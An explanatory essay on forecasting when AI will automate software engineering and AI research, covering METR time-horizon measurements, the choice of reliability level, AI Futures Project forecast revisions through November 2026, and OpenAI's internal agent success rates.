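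The model's biggest weakness, which titotal had identified, was its sensitivity to how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor sets this. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, changing the parameter could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By comparison, a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons amounts to about 13 months of growth at a 5.5-month doubling time. METR (2026) had cautioned in January that there was little data on how superexponential growth would be. Kokotajlo's own inputs gave 2029 with superexponential growth and 2034 without it, or 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months.

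### METR's model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa wrote the February note and built the simpler model it describes in about 15 hours. It has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it leaves out time horizons altogether. It tracks f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate, with an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C·S))^v)

C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C·S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads after that. With Kwa's inputs, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

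In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating a share f of tasks multiplies human research labour by 1/(1 − f). The multiplier is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. The extra labour makes software more efficient, which increases f again. Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. Automation approaches 100% without reaching it, and capability grows superexponentially only if the inputs do.

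The median date for 99% automation was in the second half of 2032. It moved past 2036 only when automation spread slowly and returns to software research also diminished steeply. The similar date somewhat supports the December forecast, since Kwa reached it without a required horizon or a reliability level. But the two models share much of their structure, and Kwa called his inputs "basically educated guesses". He assumed that AI could automate between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, a share that nobody had measured well.

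### From time horizons to coding uplift

In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used METR's new task suite and newer AI models, and shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a constant four-month doubling time, that brings the date forward by about six months. The change was a judgment about what a horizon means in practice, because METR had measured Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at little more than an hour, which doesn't show whether an Automated Coder needs one year or three.

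By August the group had moved away from time horizons and put the most weight on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI help. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons for the change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreement about superexponential growth led to vastly different dates. They still used time horizons, along with uplift and AI company revenue, as one of three ways to set the model's requirement for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had already written in December that uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed.

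The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of engineers' speed that comes from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

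Using uplift removes the need to choose a reliability level, and the required uplift is easier to estimate than a required horizon, but present uplift is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, starting from 1.04x gives a forecast of spring 2030, and starting from 4x gives September 2027, about two and a half years earlier.

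### How AI 2027 compares with events

The group also compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened since. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. In the August update, they estimated roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

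The scenario's early 2026 chapter on coding automation had held up well. The mid-2026 chapter had done worse, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a single national effort. Comparing these chapters with events tests the overall scenario, but it can't show whether 80% was the right reliability level or whether the superexponential curve was the right shape.

### The November 2026 update

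*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply revised the group's forecasts on 10 November in response to a new METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the chance of so large a speedup by November was less than 4%.

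All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is reached when a company would rather rely on such AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put his median at the end of 2028. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

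They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speedup gained per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
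| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

None of the simple extrapolations uses a time horizon, but they share a weakness, because most of the new evidence comes from one company and METR's range for the acceleration is wide. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, a twofold acceleration includes a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, and METR's range implies an AI speedup of 1.2 to 2.4 times.

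Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He argued that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and pointed out that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master other fields, where progress may depend on collecting data from outside AI research.

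## Which reliability level should anchor a forecast of automation

Forecasters and their critics have proposed success rates from below 50% to 99%. How much the choice matters depends mainly on the growth curve. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace and the required horizon stays the same, a higher reliability level delays the forecast date by:

delay = doubling time × log₂(horizon at the lower level ÷ horizon at the higher level)

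The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. At AI 2027's doubling time of 4.5 months, the usual fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is 2.3 doublings, or about 10 months. On AI 2027's superexponential curve, the same gap adds a delay of only two to four months because the final doublings are quick. The table gives the delay relative to a forecast at the 50% level, using the slope that produces a fivefold gap (0.86).

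| Reliability level | 50% horizon is longer by | Constant pace | Superexponential, Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Superexponential, Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 95% | 30 times | 22 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 98% | 90 times | 29 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 99% | 210 times | 35 months | 11 months | 6 months |

The 99% delay at a constant pace grows from 35 months to 50 if the slope is 0.6, which is close to the slope METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6. With a slope of 1, the delay is 30 months.

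### Trading reliability for task length

If success rates fall with task length at the usual rate, a model that succeeds on 80% of one-month tasks will succeed on 50% of five-month tasks, so requiring either one gives the same date. A forecaster therefore can't get a date from a reliability level without also choosing a task length.

Shortening the required horizon can have the same effect as lowering the required reliability. Kokotajlo cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one. An AI that just meets the new requirement would succeed on about 61% of three-year tasks, so he could instead have kept the three years and lowered the reliability level from 80% to 61%. Lifland's and Jurkovic's required horizons differed by much more, a factor of 83, which is nearly as much as a model's 50% and 98% horizons differ.

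Comparing a forecast with a measured time horizon is misleading when the two use different reliability levels. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gave GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. A reader compared the 25 minutes with the AI 2027 graph, which showed 4 hours at the end of 2025, and called the result strong evidence against the superexponential curve. The 80% figure was the right one to use because the graph was meant to show 80% horizons. With four months left in the year, the forecast was almost ten times GPT-5's 80% horizon but less than twice its 50% horizon.

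### The case for 50%

METR favors the 50% level mostly because it is easier to measure. It says that estimates at higher levels require many more tasks and are more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. It also expects little loss from staying at 50%, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar and higher levels should follow them.

The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, since METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. Also, 80% horizons may have grown more easily in 2025, when many were below 30 minutes, a range that Nguyen and Fithian found easy to cross. The best models have since passed that range.

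The 50% horizon is also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote in a METR note that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 3.6 doublings wide, or 16 months at AI 2027's pace, which is more than the 10-month gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

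A separate argument for 50% is that a company can tolerate many failures if it can spot them easily. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how this works in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in spring 2026 (SWE stands for software engineering). The AI first writes a set of tests and then keeps improving its program against them, so bad decisions usually get caught. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders, the AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low. Pass-or-fail scoring would probably count both projects as failures.

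When checking takes little effort, engineers can also have a model retry failed tasks, but retries don't help with tasks it fails every time. GPT-5 failed about a third of roughly two-hour tasks on every attempt. If it always passes another third and passes the rest half of the time, three attempts raise its success rate from 50% to only 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt. More attempts can't raise its rate above 67%, so people have to do the remaining tasks. The 50% level therefore suits a forecast of how much AI helps engineers better than a forecast of when a company could do without them.

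It has limits even as a forecast of help. Kwa points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. Greenblatt also thought that little of today's AI research is easy to check. His examples were writing an efficient version of an experiment from an exact specification, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a good benchmark. Most other research needs expensive experiments to check it, or judgment to choose and interpret the experiments.

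### The case for 98% or more

Kwa accepts that when mistakes are serious and hard to notice, an AI may need a success rate of at least 98% before automating the work is worthwhile. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, used a broader version of this argument to explain why AIs with one-hour horizons had automated so little. It suggested that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example, but said it didn't know the right figure in general. By its rough calculation, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour had a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

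Nobody can currently check a figure for a 99% horizon. Kwa estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, while METR's whole suite has 228. That many are needed because an AI that fails 1% of tasks still has a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so a perfect score on fewer tasks would be weak evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time.

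The tasks used to measure a 99% horizon would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no AI could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR adds that many of the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Even a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes at the usual slope.

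Choosing a high reliability level is also a poor way to account for the other obstacles on Epoch AI's list. An AI that writes emails may not know its user's schedule or what was said in last week's meeting. METR's tasks are self-contained, so an AI could pass 99% of them and still lack this information. Some tasks do require 98% reliability, but no company holds its engineers to that standard on month-long projects.

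### Comparing AI with people

A LessWrong post from 2026, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, proposes a horizon with no fixed level (an LLM is a large language model). It is the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. METR fitted a curve to the testers' results as well, and the new horizon is where the two curves cross. If h and β describe the AI's curve and H and B the human one, they cross at a task length t given by:

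log t = (β·log h − B·log H) / (β − B)

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes and the human testers' is 98 minutes, but the testers' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, where both succeed roughly 36% of the time. Measured by this crossing point, AI horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If these trends continue, the crossing point reaches one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon does so in November 2030.

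The author's main argument is that a fixed reliability level may be higher than people themselves can reach. METR's human curve predicts about 3% success on month-long tasks, so it is unclear why a human-level AI should need 50% or 80%. (The 3% appears to count a month as 720 hours, including nights. For a working month of 167 hours, the same curve gives about 7%.) People do complete month-long projects, but the author replies that nobody knows how hard METR's tasks would be at that length. They might consist of many simple steps, or they might resemble proving a difficult theorem.

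The human data are the weak point, partly because of METR's payment scheme. Epoch AI also noted that many of the testers' failures came from boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. A company's own engineers would do better. The human curve also extrapolates far beyond the data, since METR's testers worked on tasks of less than a day.

Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, because its slope (about 0.58) was so close to the human slope (0.55) that the formula divides by almost zero. When the author tried a stronger baseline, in which people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the horizon fell to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author warned against reading much into the 444-billion-minute figure and called for better human data.

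Another problem with the jump is that an AI can get a longer human-relative horizon by failing easy tasks. Opus 4.5 was a little less reliable on short tasks than earlier leading models, which flattened its curve, and a flatter curve crosses the human one later.

The projected dates vary much less than the horizons. Using a superexponential curve, the author expected AI to beat METR's testers at every task length by September 2026. The date moved to late December 2026 if people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and to April 2027 if they succeed on 80%. But the fit uses few models and changes depending on which ones the author includes.

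Comparing AI with people is still the right principle for the Automated Coder, since that milestone is defined by comparison with a company's engineers. Lifland's reasoning for AI 2027 also started from a comparison with people. But forecasters lack those engineers' success rate on long tasks. More accurate task times alone wouldn't provide it. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for failed human attempts lengthens AI horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling.

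### Does the slope stay fixed?

Converting a time horizon from one reliability level to another requires assuming how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A reader commenting on the human-relative analysis listed the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons for several models: 3.5 for an early GPT-3.5 model, 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 8.5 for a version of DeepSeek R1 and 10.6 for Opus 4.5. At a 4.5-month doubling time, these ratios put the 80% date 8 to 15 months after the 50% date. The author found that the curves had become flatter over time, but the trend was noisy. Much of the variation between models may also be noise, since a single slope shared by all models predicted left-out tasks best in METR's tests.

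The kind of task probably changes the slope more. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AIs would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If those horizons were two working years and one working day, the ratio between them would be 500, compared with 13 under the usual slope. The implied slope would be about 0.35, which puts the 80% horizon at two weeks. Dividing the 50% horizon by five would instead give nearly five months.

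This is a forecast, and Greenblatt warned that the 90% figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. He also considered "reliability" slightly misleading and thought "success rate" might be more accurate, because most failures come from some tasks being harder for the AI than others. On that view, a flat slope reflects differences in task difficulty as much as inconsistency in the AI.

Greenblatt's estimates also suggest that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice between 50% and 80%. He thought the 50% horizon was around 20 times as long on these easily checked tasks as on METR's suite, but only a half to a third as long on randomly chosen work inside AI companies as on the suite. On work that needs judgment, models can fall short of even 50% reliability. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according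 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Success rates inside OpenAI

The best evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. It estimates how often agents complete tasks from researchers without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays the success rates for two lengths of task. The last three rows of the table are rough estimates made by fitting METR's type of curve to those rates, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range.

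| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. If one forecaster extended the 50% trend and another extended the 80% trend, they would get very different dates, and no fixed conversion factor would reconcile them. The 80% figures are much less secure because they are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so the flatter slope may partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

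*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at the 80% level. For the same models, horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario was more than 110 times too high for both. Naam concludes that these forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. The gap is much wider than Greenblatt's factor of two or three, but part of it comes from different scoring. METR gives its AIs clean, well-specified tasks, while OpenAI's figures cover whatever researchers asked for.

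OpenAI's measurements have their own problems. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) estimated the human time for each task, used an AI classifier to judge success, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models. Agents therefore almost meet an 80% reliability requirement on the first kind of work but fall far below even 50% on the second.

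OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, although the agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when left alone. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. An AI would count as an Automated Coder only if a company were willing to give up all its human software engineers for it.
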